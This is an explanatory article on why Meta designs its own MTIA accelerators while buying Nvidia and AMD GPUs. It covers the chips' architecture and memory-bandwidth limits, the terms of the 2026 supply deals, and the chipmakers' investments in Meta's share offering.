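# Why Meta builds its own MTIA chips while still buying Nvidia and AMD GPUs

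## What Meta announced in March 2026 and the terms needed to follow it

Meta Platforms, the company behind Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, designs some of the chips that run its artificial intelligence. It calls the family the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator, or MTIA, and uses the chips only in its own data centres. On 11 March 2026 it announced four new generations of MTIA, which it plans to deploy by the end of 2027. Weeks earlier Meta had placed very large orders with outside chipmakers. On 17 February it agreed to buy millions of processors from Nvidia, the leading seller of AI chips, and on 24 February it agreed to buy up to 6 gigawatts of them from Nvidia's rival AMD. (The gigawatt is a unit of electric power, and the industry now sizes its largest chip orders that way.)

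Meta plans four more generations of its own chips while buying millions from other companies. SiliconANGLE's *Meta agrees to buy millions more AI chips from Nvidia* (2026) treated the February order as a reason to doubt the in-house hardware. In its March newsroom statement, Meta (2026) described the combination as a deliberate "portfolio approach" in which it buys from several suppliers and keeps MTIA at the centre of its plans, because no single chip suits all its work. Other large buyers of GPUs have made a similar choice. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new MTIA lineup joins hyperscalers' unified push for dedicated inferencing chips* lists Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division alongside Meta.

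### The four chips

Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Meta's New AI Chip Is Coming in 2027* that Meta designs the chips with Broadcom, an American semiconductor company, and that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. The purposes and dates below come from *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (2026), Meta's technical post accompanying the announcement. The code names emerged later.

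| Chip | Main purpose | Position in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training the models that rank posts and advertisements | In production |
| MTIA 400 | Generative AI in general, with ranking work still possible | Lab tests finished, deployment in preparation |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Running generative AI models | Mass deployment planned for early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Running generative AI models at lower cost | Mass deployment planned for 2027 |

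"In production" means that the chip does live work in Meta's data centres. These four chips follow two earlier generations, MTIA 100 and MTIA 200, and Meta had already deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips by March. Arke is the fifth MTIA chip overall, though some press reports call it the third generation, which is right if one counts from the MTIA 300. The purposes in the table are not exclusive. Meta expects the 400, 450 and 500 to handle every kind of AI work it does, and intends to use them mainly for running generative models into 2027.

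### Accelerators, GPUs and custom chips

An AI model is a large collection of numbers called parameters. Using the model means multiplying some input by those numbers and adding up the results, billions of times. A central processing unit (CPU) does this slowly because it is designed to carry out varied instructions one after another. An accelerator is a processor built to do this arithmetic quickly, usually with many small arithmetic units working at the same time.

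Most accelerators on the market are graphics processing units, or GPUs. Engineers first developed them to draw video game graphics, which requires much the same bulk arithmetic. Nvidia and AMD now sell GPUs for data centres that are not used for graphics. These are merchant GPUs, which means they are general-purpose products sold to many customers and have to serve all of those customers' uses reasonably well.

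A custom chip, also called an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), serves a narrower set of tasks than a GPU. Its designers can leave out what those tasks never use and use the space for what they need constantly. The chip may do other jobs badly, however, and if only one company uses it, that company has to recover the whole cost of the design from its own savings. MTIA chips are custom chips. Both they and GPUs are accelerators, and the two categories can overlap. *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running* (Dina, 2026) reports that AMD is also preparing a custom version of its Instinct GPU for Meta's workloads.

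### Training and inference

Training means computing a model's parameters from data. Inference means running the finished model to get an answer, a score or an image. Meta trains and runs two broad kinds of model, which have different hardware needs.

When someone opens Instagram, Meta's software has a fraction of a second to choose which advertisements to show from a large pool of candidates. A ranking and recommendation (R&R) model takes in what Meta knows about the person and about each advertisement, and gives each advertisement a score, such as the estimated chance of a click. The software ranks the candidates by score and shows the ones at the top. Using a trained model this way is called inference. Training happens beforehand, on records of which advertisements people saw and whether they clicked. Training software compares the model's predictions with the records and adjusts the model's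 parameters a little at a time until the errors shrink. Because people's interests change and new advertisements arrive all the time, Meta has to keep retraining the model.

Ranking and recommendation (R&R) models were Meta's dominant AI workload before generative AI took off, and Meta built its first custom chips for them. Bloomberg's *Meta Plans to Develop Custom Chips to Train Its AI Models* (2026) reported that Meta's chief financial officer, Susan Li, told an investor conference a week before the March announcement that the company had deployed its own chips most widely for R&R.

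When someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg, a large language model produces the answer. This is a type of generative model, which means it produces new text or images. Software splits the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model processes the whole question together, then generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token takes another pass through the parameters, so a 300-token answer takes roughly 300 passes, whereas the advertisement needed a single score.

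Pre-training, the largest stage of training a language model, can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. But a company pays for a training run once per model, while its inference costs grow with every question users ask. Yee Jiun Song, Meta's vice president of engineering, says in *Meta Plans 4 New In-House Chips for Data Center Eco-System*, a news report on the March announcement, that demand for inference is "exploding at the moment" and is the company's current focus.

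### FLOPS and memory

Chipmakers state arithmetic speed in FLOPS, floating-point operations per second. The same chip can have different FLOPS ratings for different number formats, so a rating means little unless the format is given. Engineers can store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits, or in a low-precision format such as MX8 (8 bits) or MX4 (4 bits). Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster and the model smaller, but it can make the model's answers worse. The highest FLOPS rating is usually for the lowest-precision format.

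For the chatbot, memory speed is often the limit, rather than arithmetic. The parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor, and the processor has to fetch them for every pass. Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters, uses all of them for each token, and stores each in 8 bits, or one byte, for a total of 100 gigabytes. If the memory's bandwidth, the rate at which it delivers data, is 10 terabytes a second, one pass takes at least a hundredth of a second, so a single user gets at most 100 tokens a second. Doubling the chip's FLOPS would not change that limit, but either doubling the bandwidth or storing each parameter in 4 bits would raise it to 200.

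Real systems ease the limit by processing many users' requests together, so one fetch of the parameters serves them all. Arithmetic speed then starts to matter again, as it does in training, where the processor works on long stretches of text at once. Meta still calls HBM bandwidth the most important factor in generative inference, and that judgement shaped the MTIA 450 and 500.

Large models also need more memory than any one chip has, so manufacturers link accelerators closely enough to work on one model together. The linked group is called a scale-up domain. The MTIA 400 comes in racks of 72 chips that form one such domain. The racks Meta is buying, Nvidia's Vera Rubin system and AMD's Helios, also hold 72 GPUs each, according to Deutscher (2026) in *Nvidia, AMD to buy $4B in Meta shares*.

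### Why orders come in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what a large nuclear reactor produces. An order for 6 gigawatts of GPUs means enough equipment to draw that much power when it is all running. Companies measure orders this way partly because electricity is often the scarcest thing a data centre needs, so a company planning one knows its power supply long before it knows which chips it will install. AMD also says its agreement with Meta covers several years and several generations of hardware, and nobody can say today how many chips from a generation still in design will add up to a given amount of power.

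SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the most advanced of the new MTIA chips is rated at 1,700 watts, so a gigawatt would power about 588,000 of them. The real number would be lower because CPUs and network switches draw on the same supply, as does cooling if the contract counts it. The chip count also doesn't measure how much work the chips do, since a later generation may produce far more tokens from the same gigawatt.

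### Song's case for building chips

Song is the public voice of the MTIA programme and one of five engineers who signed the technical post of 11 March. Converge Digest's *AI Infrastructure Summit* (2025) gives Song's post as vice president of engineering for Infra Foundation, Meta's infrastructure group, and puts Song's time at the company at 15 years as of September 2025. When Meta announced the four chips, Song explained to the American business news channel CNBC why a company that buys so many GPUs also wants its own accelerators. The reasons, in paraphrase, were these:

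- A chip designed around Meta's own workloads gives more performance for the money than a chip designed for everyone's.
- Meta gains a further source of supply and depends less on any one vendor.
- A buyer with an alternative of its own has more bargaining power over price.
- Control of the design leaves Meta free to adapt its hardware as its AI workloads change.

On the same day, Bloomberg's *Meta Preparing to Deploy Four New Homegrown Chips to Handle AI* (2026) similarly described the programme as a way to diversify Meta's hardware sources, reduce its reliance on outside chipmakers and lower costs.

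"Performance for the money" is usually judged against total cost of ownership (TCO), which is the purchase price plus the cost of power, cooling, space and upkeep over the chip's working life. A cheap chip that wastes electricity can have a higher TCO than an expensive, efficient one.

Designers plan a chip around the models they expect, but according to Meta's technical post, the hardware often reaches production two years later, when workloads may have changed. Meta wants to shorten the wait by releasing a new chip about every six months. It builds each one from chiplets, small pieces of silicon packaged together, so that its engineers can replace one piece without redesigning the rest.

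### From the February orders to the October agreements

- 17 February 2026: Meta agrees to buy millions of Nvidia GPUs.
- 24 February: Meta and AMD announce their agreement for up to 6 gigawatts of GPUs. The deal also lets Meta acquire up to 10% of AMD, as Chapman (2026), in *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, reports.
- 4 March: Susan Li says that Meta still plans to develop chips of its own for training AI models.
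- 11 March: Meta announces the MTIA 300, 400, 450 and 500.
- 9 July: Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, relays a Reuters report that an MTIA chip will enter production that month and that Meta aims to roughly double its computing capacity.
- 24 August: Krishnamurthy and Bland (2026), in *MTIA 300*, describe the first MTIA chip that Meta optimised for training R&R models.
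- 1 September: Meta receives its first 12 Arke chips from TSMC. Engineers run Meta's own models on them at once, along with models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to Abdullahi.
- Mid-September: Meta says that Arke will enter its data centres in the first half of 2027. Gestión's *Meta alista su propio chip de IA, así será “Astrid”* (2026) reports that the design of Astrid is about a month from completion. Song expects the new chips to beat Nvidia's on performance per watt and per dollar, according to now財經's *Meta:明年上半年將部署AI晶片Arke*, a Hong Kong report that puts Astrid's arrival in data centres at the end of 2027.
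- 26 October: NVIDIA announces that Meta intends to deploy more of its Vera Rubin systems, and that it will itself invest $3 billion in Meta's share offering.
- 27 October: AMD announces that Meta has installed its first Helios racks and is testing them, and pledges $1 billion to the same offering. Broadcom, Meta's partner on MTIA, is buying shares as well, probably another $1 billion by Deutscher's reckoning.

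## How the MTIA chips are built and what changes from the 300 to the 500

The MTIA 100 and 200, Meta's first two AI chips, each have 64 small processors, called processing elements, in an eight-by-eight grid. Meta built them to run R&R models, which consist mostly of lookup tables. A table holds a short row of numbers for each post, page or advertiser it covers, and each prediction uses only a few of those rows. *Meta's Second Generation AI Chip* (Coburn, Tang and colleagues, 2025) puts such tables at 90% of the size of Meta's production models, which range from 50 gigabytes to 2 terabytes. They need a lot of memory, though most of it can be slow. The MTIA 200 therefore has up to 128 gigabytes of LPDDR, the low-power memory common in phones, and 256 megabytes of SRAM, a much faster on-chip memory, for the data a model needs most often. The SRAM delivers 2.7 terabytes a second, compared with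 0.2 for the LPDDR. In production, the SRAM serves 40–60% of the table lookups and over 95% of the memory accesses in the rest of the model. The MTIA 200's power limit is 85 watts.

### Why Meta moved to HBM and chiplets

This memory is too slow for language models. Coburn and colleagues tried the MTIA 200 on Llama 2 7B, a Meta language model with 7 billion parameters. The chip processed the question within their limit of 600 milliseconds, but it took longer than the 60 milliseconds they allowed for each token of the answer. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 14 gigabytes, far more than the SRAM holds, and reading them from the LPDDR for each token takes about 68 milliseconds, so better software could not have brought one chip under the limit without shrinking the model.

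LPDDR also has no built-in error correction, so the chip's memory controller has to correct errors, which slows the chip down. Meta knew this when it designed the MTIA 200 but had no large-scale data on how often LPDDR fails, so it put off deciding whether to switch the correction on. Once the chips were in its data centres, 24% of a sample of 1,700 servers showed memory errors. Meta then switched the correction on, which reduced the chip's throughput by 10–15%.

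The MTIA 300 replaces the MTIA 200's LPDDR with 216 gigabytes of HBM, which has 30 times the bandwidth. Meta made this change for recommendation models, before it shifted the MTIA family towards generative AI. Training these models requires both reading and rewriting their lookup tables, and memory is usually the bottleneck. More memory also lets each chip work on a larger batch of examples, so a training job needs fewer chips and less traffic between them.

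The 300 is also the first MTIA chip that Meta assembled from chiplets. It has one compute chiplet with the grid of processing elements, two network chiplets, and the HBM stacks. TSMC can make each kind of chiplet with the manufacturing process that suits it best. ServeTheHome's *Meta’s MTIA Custom AI Silicon at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a live report of a talk Meta gave at a chip industry conference in August, lists a 3-nanometre process for the compute chiplet and an older 5-nanometre one for input and output. The compute chiplet has some spare processing elements, so it may still be usable if it has a small manufacturing flaw.

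### Inside a processing element

Meta lists five main parts in each processing element of the 300 and refers readers to the paper by Coburn and colleagues for details. The detailed figures below therefore describe the MTIA 200, whose processing elements have much the same parts.

Two RISC-V vector cores run the program. RISC-V is an open instruction set that any company may use to design processors, and a vector core can apply a single instruction to a whole row of numbers. On the MTIA 200, only one of the two cores could do this. The cores send commands to specialised units, which do most of the heavy arithmetic. *Triton for MTIA* (2026), a paper on programming the MTIA 200, describes a separate command processor that checks which commands depend on one another and schedules them.

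The DMA (direct memory access) engine moves data between the chip's larger memories and the element's scratch memory, which is 384 kilobytes on the MTIA 200. It does this while the other units compute, so they spend less time waiting for data.

The dot-product engine multiplies matrices, which is the bulk of the work in most AI models. It keeps one block of numbers in place and streams another past it, multiplying and adding along the way. Each of the MTIA 200's 64 engines performs up to 2.76 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives the chip its rating of 177 teraFLOPS.

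The chip computes a large matrix product in pieces, and the reduction engine adds them up. The engine can also pass a running total directly to the next processing element, so several elements can contribute to one sum without sending their partial results through main memory.

The special-function unit handles the steps that follow matrix multiplication, such as the activation function, a fixed curve that the model applies to every number in the result. On the MTIA 200, this unit approximates such curves from stored tables. ServeTheHome reports that the MTIA 400's version can also collect 64 values from scattered positions in a single clock cycle.

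While the dot-product engine multiplies one block, the DMA engine can fetch the next and the special-function unit can finish the previous one. The design is weaker on operations its engineers did not plan for, which may fit none of the specialised units. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into proportions that add up to one, took five separate steps on the MTIA 200, and Meta's programmers had to balance them across both cores and the specialised units. The special-function unit handled user histories of uneven length so badly that the programmers moved much of that work to the vector core. Coburn and colleagues concede that a GPU's general-purpose cores handle such changes more easily. Still, the programmable cores let the MTIA 200 run recommendation models that Meta developed after it had frozen the chip's design, which gives some support to Song's claim about adapting to new workloads.

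### The network inside the MTIA 300

Training an R&R model can take hundreds of accelerators, and no single chip can hold all the lookup tables, so Meta divides the tables among them. For every batch of training examples, each chip needs rows that other chips hold, and the chips exchange these rows in an operation called an AllToAll. Afterwards they add together the corrections each has computed, in an AllReduce, so that they all update the shared part of the model in the same way. Engineers call these group exchanges collectives.

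On a GPU, the communication software runs on the same cores that do the training arithmetic, so each slows the other down. The data may also have to cross PCIe, the standard connection between a server's components, to reach a separate network card. The MTIA 300 avoids both problems, according to Krishnamurthy and Bland. Its two network chiplets each hold six 800-gigabit-per-second network controllers, so data can move at a total of 1.2 terabytes a second without crossing PCIe.

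Meta can connect any of the twelve controllers either to the switches inside a rack (scale-up) or to those between racks (scale-out). *HCCL* (Bland, Antunes and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the chip's communication software, describes an initial wiring of eight for scale-up and two for scale-out, with two in reserve. Meta's published specification differs slightly, giving 1 terabyte a second for scale-up and 200 gigabytes a second for scale-out, which would take all twelve.

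The 300 has 16 message engines to run the collectives. Each contains a RISC-V core, an interface to the network controllers, and a near-memory compute block that does little more than copy and add data. If four chips each hold a correction to the same parameters, the first sends its numbers to the second, where the near-memory block adds them to the second chip's own. The second sends the sum to the third, and so on until the total is complete. The chips then pass the total around. The server's CPU writes out this sequence in advance, including which steps must wait for which. Once the instructions are on the chip, the message engines carry them out without help from the CPU or the processing elements. Together, the 16 near-memory blocks can process 2.8 terabytes a second, more than twice what the network can deliver, so the additions keep up with the arriving data.

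Meta also reduced the delay in passing requests to the network controller. Software normally writes a request to memory and then signals the controller, which must read the request from memory before acting on it. On the MTIA 300, software writes the request directly to the controller, and that write also serves as the signal. This saves about 800 nanoseconds per request.

Bland and colleagues tested the separation by running a large matrix multiplication on 16 chips while the message engines performed 100 collectives in a row. The multiplication lost about 0.5% of its speed. In its August post, Meta (2026) contrasts this with losses of over 20% on GPUs but doesn't name the GPU model or the test. The MTIA 300 was notably faster than Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, at collectives with 16 or more accelerators or with messages above 16 megabytes, while the H100 tended to be faster on small messages.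 On one production recommendation model with 150 billion parameters, spread over 40 accelerators, Meta measured total communication time 3.9 times shorter than on an equivalent GPU cluster. Communication is only part of training time, so the whole job would speed up by less.

The result on small messages matters for the later chips because generating text involves frequent, small exchanges where delay is more important than bandwidth. To reduce that delay, Meta's engineers added a route that lets a processing element send its request directly to the network controller, bypassing the message engine's scheduling. With this route, they completed small collectives within one rack in under 6 microseconds. Bland and colleagues attribute most of the remaining delay to travel time across the network, which software can do little to reduce.

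### The four chips compared

The Decoder's *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs* reproduces the specifications that Meta published in March.

| | MTIA 300 | MTIA 400 | MTIA 450 | MTIA 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 288 | 288 | 384–512 |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 6.1 | 9.2 | 18.4 | 27.6 |
| MX4 (4-bit) petaFLOPS | not supported | 12 | 21 | 30 |
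| FP8/MX8 (8-bit) petaFLOPS | 1.2 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
| BF16 (16-bit) petaFLOPS | 0.6 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Power limit per module (watts) | 800 | 1,200 | 1,400 | 1,700 |
| Scale-up domain (chips) | 16 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Speed per chip within the domain (TB/s) | 1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Speed per chip to other domains (GB/s) | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

A petaFLOPS is a million billion operations a second. The network speeds are for traffic in one direction; some vendors add both directions together, which doubles the figure. In the MX formats, a block of numbers shares one scaling factor, so each number needs fewer bits. At the August conference, Meta reported a slightly higher bandwidth for the MTIA 400, 9.4 terabytes a second.

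With the MTIA 400, Meta moved from a chip for recommendation models to one that could also run large generative models, which need far more arithmetic and often more memory than 16 linked chips can offer. The package has two compute chiplets and a separate chiplet that connects to the server's CPU. ServeTheHome counts 48 working processing elements on each compute chiplet, or 96 in all, against 72 on the MTIA 300. The 400 can do five times as much 8-bit arithmetic as the 300 with only a third more elements, so much of the gain must come from the elements themselves, in which Meta packed the multiplying circuits more densely. The 400 still has features for R&R work, including a cache that keeps the most frequently used parts of the lookup tables close to the accelerator.

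XPU.pub's *Meta Bares MTIA Roadmap, Accelerates NPU Development* (2026) finds that the MTIA 400 has more memory bandwidth than Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and higher peak throughput in both 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic. The comparison uses published peak ratings, and Blackwell is the generation before the Vera Rubin systems that Meta is now buying.

The MTIA 450 is a more selective upgrade. Its HBM bandwidth doubles while its capacity stays the same, and 4-bit arithmetic rises by 75% while 8-bit arithmetic rises by only 17%. Meta chose these increases for language model inference, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. The extra 4-bit arithmetic speeds up those blocks. Meta also added circuits for softmax and other parts of attention, the mechanism by which a language model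 relates each token to earlier ones. Softmax was among the operations that programmers had trouble with on the MTIA 200. The 450 can also mix number formats within a calculation without the overhead of converting them in software, and it supports formats that Meta designed.

For the MTIA 500, Meta replaces the two compute chiplets with four smaller ones in a two-by-two arrangement. Smaller dies are generally easier to manufacture without defects. Memory bandwidth rises by another 50%, 4-bit arithmetic throughput by 43%, and HBM capacity by up to 80%.

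### One rack for three generations

The MTIA 400, 450 and 500 share a chassis, a rack and a network design, so Meta can install each new chip in the space built for the previous one. A full rack holds 72 accelerators in 18 trays of four, connected by switches built into the rack. A rack of MTIA 400s has about 20.7 terabytes of HBM, enough for models many times larger than one chip could hold.

Heat limits where such racks can go. Meta's version uses air-assisted liquid cooling, in which liquid carries heat from the chips to neighbouring cooling racks, where air removes it. Meta can therefore install the system in older data centres without their own liquid cooling. The racks can also use a building's liquid supply where one exists.

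Reusing the rack saves design time, but the shared design has to allow for the MTIA 500's higher power and heat. At their power limits, 72 MTIA 400s draw about 86 kilowatts and 72 MTIA 500s about 122, or 42% more, before counting the CPUs and switches. Memory bandwidth triples from the 400 to the 500, but each chip's scale-up connection stays at 1.2 terabytes a second. Work that involves a lot of traffic between chips may therefore gain less from the MTIA 500 than its memory and arithmetic ratings imply.

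Meta may already be planning larger domains for the MTIA 500 than the 72 chips listed in the March specification. ServeTheHome reports from the August talk that Meta will put more emphasis on scaling with the 500 and follow the industry towards domains of more than 72 chips. This would require at least some changes to the network that the three chips were meant to share.

### The 25-fold increase in computing power

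Meta says that compute rises 25-fold, from 1.2 petaFLOPS in MX8 on the MTIA 300 to 30 petaFLOPS in MX4 on the MTIA 500. With MX8 on both chips, it rises about 8-fold, from 1.2 to 10 petaFLOPS, and the 16-bit ratings rise by the same factor. The remaining factor of three comes from switching from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers.

The 25-fold figure fairly describes the increase in peak speed for a model that works well in 4 bits, since the MTIA 300 has no 4-bit mode to compare with. A model that loses too much accuracy in 4 bits would get the 8-fold increase. Experience with the MTIA 200 gives some reason for caution. It could process 8-bit integers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, but Coburn and colleagues report that Meta kept most of its recommendation models at 16 bits, because conversion offset part of the speed gain and the sensitive layers lost quality. Language models may tolerate short formats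 better, and Meta designed the newer formats with them in mind.

The 8-fold rise also looks large partly because the MTIA 300 started low. Meta deliberately gave it relatively little arithmetic capacity, since R&R training depends more on memory and communication. Most of the rise came in one step, when the MTIA 400 reached five times the 300's 8-bit speed. The step from the 400 to the 500 is a better guide to how quickly the inference chips are improving, because both are intended for generative AI. Between them, MX4 speed rises 2.5-fold and memory bandwidth 3-fold, while power rises 42%.

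Memory bandwidth rises 4.5-fold from the MTIA 300 to the 500, and changes in number format don't affect that figure. Based on the chips' ratings, bandwidth per watt is about 7.6 gigabytes a second for the 300, 7.7 for the 400, 13 for the 450 and 16 for the 500. The main gains begin with the 450, the first chip that Meta designed mainly for generative inference.

### Why bandwidth limits text generation

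The language model in the earlier example uses 100 billion parameters for each token. Stored in 4 bits each on an MTIA 500, those parameters occupy 50 gigabytes. The chip reads 27.6 terabytes a second, which allows 552 decoding steps, or passes through the model, a second. One user on one chip can therefore receive at most 552 tokens a second.

The arithmetic limit is far higher. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so each token requires about 200 billion operations. At 30 petaFLOPS, the chip could process 150,000 tokens a second. So with a single user, more than 99% of its arithmetic capacity sits idle while it waits for memory.

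Batching, or serving many users' requests with each read of the parameters, closes the gap. As long as the arithmetic for the batch takes less time than the reading, additional users cost almost nothing:

| Requests in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second in total | Arithmetic in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 ms | 552 | 552 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.8 ms | 552 | 8,800 | 6% |
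| 64 | 1.8 ms | 552 | 35,300 | 24% |
| 272 | 1.8 ms | 552 | 150,000 | 100% |
| 544 | 3.6 ms | 276 | 150,000 | 100% |

On the MTIA 500, the bandwidth and arithmetic limits meet at a batch of about 272 requests. Larger batches slow each user's answer without increasing total output. The MTIA 400 needs a batch of about 326 to use all its arithmetic, and the MTIA 450 needs about 285. These figures differ only modestly because Meta increased 4-bit arithmetic almost as quickly as bandwidth. The larger benefit is speed, since at any batch size below about 272, each user gets answers three times as fast on the 500 as on the 400.

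Real chips fall short of these totals, mainly because users do not share all the data the model needs. The model also has to consult the earlier tokens of each conversation, and the chip keeps the data for those tokens in memory separately for every user. Yilong Zhao, Jiaming Tang and colleagues write in an abstract for MLSys' *Poster Session 3* that long answers make generation memory-bound because every new token attends to all the previous ones.

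If each conversation needs 1 gigabyte of such data, the chip must read 322 gigabytes per step with 272 users instead of 50, and the total falls from 150,000 tokens a second to about 23,000. Adding more users hardly helps because each one adds another gigabyte to read, so the total can never exceed 27,600 tokens a second, however much arithmetic the chip can do. Memory capacity also limits the number of users. After loading the model, an MTIA 450 has room for 238 such conversations, and a 500 with 512 gigabytes has room for 462.

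Batching also helps less with mixture-of-experts models, because different users' tokens go to different experts and a batch may have to read many more parameters than any one token uses. If the full set of experts is too large for a single chip, the work spreads across the rack and depends on the scale-up network.

Both complications are reasons to add memory bandwidth and capacity, as Meta is doing. Demand for them is likely to grow as AI agents take on longer tasks. Agents often work with much longer contexts than ordinary chatbots do (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, *Combating the Memory Walls*, 2026).

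HBM is still a compromise between speed and capacity. Cerebras, Groq and other companies have built chips that keep the model entirely in SRAM, which is faster than HBM but holds much less per chip. Song told an interviewer in September that Meta's HBM-based chips are its workhorses for general inference and are not meant for the market for extremely fast responses (杨, *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖*). Meta plans to emphasize speed and throughput more in the chips that follow the MTIA 500.

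## What Meta is buying from Nvidia, AMD and Google

The MTIA 450 and 500 will not reach Meta's data centres until 2027. Meanwhile, Meta is buying accelerators from Nvidia, AMD and Google on very different terms. AMD has agreed to a maximum quantity and a date for the first deliveries. Nvidia and Meta have spoken only of "millions" of GPUs, and neither Google nor Meta has announced a quantity for Google's chips.

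### The February agreement with Nvidia

Meta's order of 17 February covers GPUs, CPUs and networking equipment. According to SiliconANGLE, Meta will buy millions of Nvidia's Vera Rubin GPUs and a similar number of its Grace CPUs. The companies did not publish exact quantities, a price or a delivery schedule. SiliconANGLE expected the deal to be worth billions of dollars. The total could reach tens of billions, since two million GPUs alone would cost $40 billion at an assumed $20,000 each.

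The number of CPUs is surprisingly high. A Vera Rubin rack pairs 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, so Meta would need only half as many CPUs as GPUs if it put them all in such racks. If SiliconANGLE's description is right, many of the CPUs will probably go into servers without GPUs. AI agents are one reason to want more CPUs. When an agent books a trip, the model that decides what to do next runs on GPUs, but CPUs coordinate the steps, run any code and manage the data, according to 台灣產經新聞網's *從EPYC到Helios，AMD與Meta攜手擴展AI的未來* (2026), a text from AMD.

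### AMD's 6 gigawatts and the share warrant

AMD (2026) calls its 24 February agreement with Meta "definitive", but the quantity is "up to" 6 gigawatts of Instinct GPUs, over several years and several generations. AMD has named a product and a date only for the first gigawatt. It planned to start shipping that gigawatt in the second half of 2026, using a custom GPU based on its MI450 design and a new generation of its EPYC CPUs, code-named Venice. Both go into Helios racks, which AMD and Meta developed together through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data centre designs. AMD lists the deployment of the full 6 gigawatts, and its timing, among the expectations that may turn out differently.

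AMD gave Meta a strong incentive to buy the whole amount. It issued Meta a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares, or about 10% of the company. The price is one cent a share, as an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) notes, so the shares are practically free. Meta can obtain them only if several conditions hold:

- AMD has to ship the GPUs. The first block of shares becomes available after the first gigawatt, and further blocks follow as Meta's purchases rise to six.
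- AMD's share price has to reach certain thresholds.
- Meta has to meet technical and commercial milestones before it can use the warrant.
- Meta has to act before the warrant expires, which ICTbusiness reports will happen in February 2031.

The warrant is in effect a rebate that grows with both Meta's purchases and AMD's share price. At an illustrative price of $200 a share, all 160 million shares would be worth $32 billion, and Meta would pay $1.6 million for them. That is a discount of more than $5 billion for each of the 6 gigawatts. If Meta stopped after the first gigawatt, it would lose the later blocks of shares. Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta* notes that AMD mentioned the warrant near the end of its announcement, while Meta left it out of its own.

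To earn the shares in full, Meta has to take all 6 gigawatts before the warrant expires in early 2031, an average of about 1.3 gigawatts a year from mid-2026. The deadline applies only to the shares, so Meta could still buy GPUs after it.

### Why estimates of the AMD deal differ

Neither company announced a total price. Fortune put the value at up to $100 billion in a headline on the day of the agreement. The Associated Press wrote the next day that it could exceed $100 billion, and Neowin attributed a similar estimate to analysts.

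The best public clue to the price comes from AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su. Entrepreneur India's *Meta Partners with AMD To Deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs* (2026) repeats her remark to the Financial Times that each gigawatt is worth "double-digit billions". Six gigawatts would therefore cost at least $60 billion. Her remark is also consistent with a total of $100 billion, or about $17 billion per gigawatt, and with $120 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt.

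Estimates are also higher if they include the CPUs and networking equipment in a Helios rack as well as the GPUs. Most of the GPUs belong to generations that AMD has not yet priced. All the totals assume that Meta buys the full 6 gigawatts. If it bought only the first gigawatt, the deal would be worth between $10 billion and $20 billion at the prices above. None of the estimates appears to subtract the value of the warrant.

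### What changed in October

Meta has needed more computing power since it launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in September. Muse can use websites, handle email and book travel, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. Over 10 million people in the United States and Canada set it up in about six weeks, and around a quarter of them use it daily, according to Meta's October earnings call, as reported in *AMD砸67亿入股Meta！首批Helios系统已安装测试* (孙, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors that the computing power Muse needs is one reason Meta has not launched it worldwide. Besides buying more hardware, Meta is trying to reduce the computing power it needs, and expects to cut the computing cost of each unit of service to less than a tenth of its current level within a year.

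NVIDIA announced on 26 October that Meta "intends to expand" its use of Vera Rubin systems and of Vera CPUs, the successors to Grace, but gave no quantities or dates. Meta will also install Spectrum-X networking equipment, which connects servers across a data centre, and BlueField-4 chips, which take over networking, storage and security tasks from other processors. The two companies will work together to make the Muse models faster and cheaper to run. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Invests $3 Billion in Meta, Locking In Next-Gen Hardware Demand* (2026) describes all this as a commitment by Meta that locks in demand, but an intention to expand with no stated quantity isn't a firm order.

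AMD's announcement a day later mostly covered progress on the existing agreement, whose ceiling stayed at 6 gigawatts. In July, Meta had early access to Helios and was testing it with AMD's engineers. By late October, the first Helios systems were in place at Meta. *AMD Bets $1 Billion On Meta* (Lilly, 2026) quotes Su as saying "Helios now running at Meta", but the racks were still in testing. The AMD GPUs already in live use at Meta are earlier Instinct models. *AMD 宣布向 Meta 投资 10 亿美元深化 AI 基础设施合作* (杨, 2026) reports that they train AI models and run ranking and recommendation, and that the custom MI450-based GPU is still to come.

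AMD's EPYC CPUs are more established at Meta, which has installed millions of them over several generations. Some now run the separate computing environments behind Muse. Meta is also a lead customer for Venice and is working with AMD on its successor, Verano.

### Chipmakers as Meta shareholders

On 26 October Meta also announced that it would raise up to $95 billion by selling stock. It had not sold new shares to the public since 2013. Investors' demand was high enough for Meta to enlarge the first part almost at once, bringing the possible total to $97.5 billion:

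| Part of the sale | Amount | Position at the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| Common stock | $25 billion, up from $22.5 billion | Priced at $625 a share |
| Preferred stock that later converts into common stock | $12.5 billion | Priced |
| Gradual sales at the market price | Up to $60 billion | Planned to start in the first quarter of 2027 |

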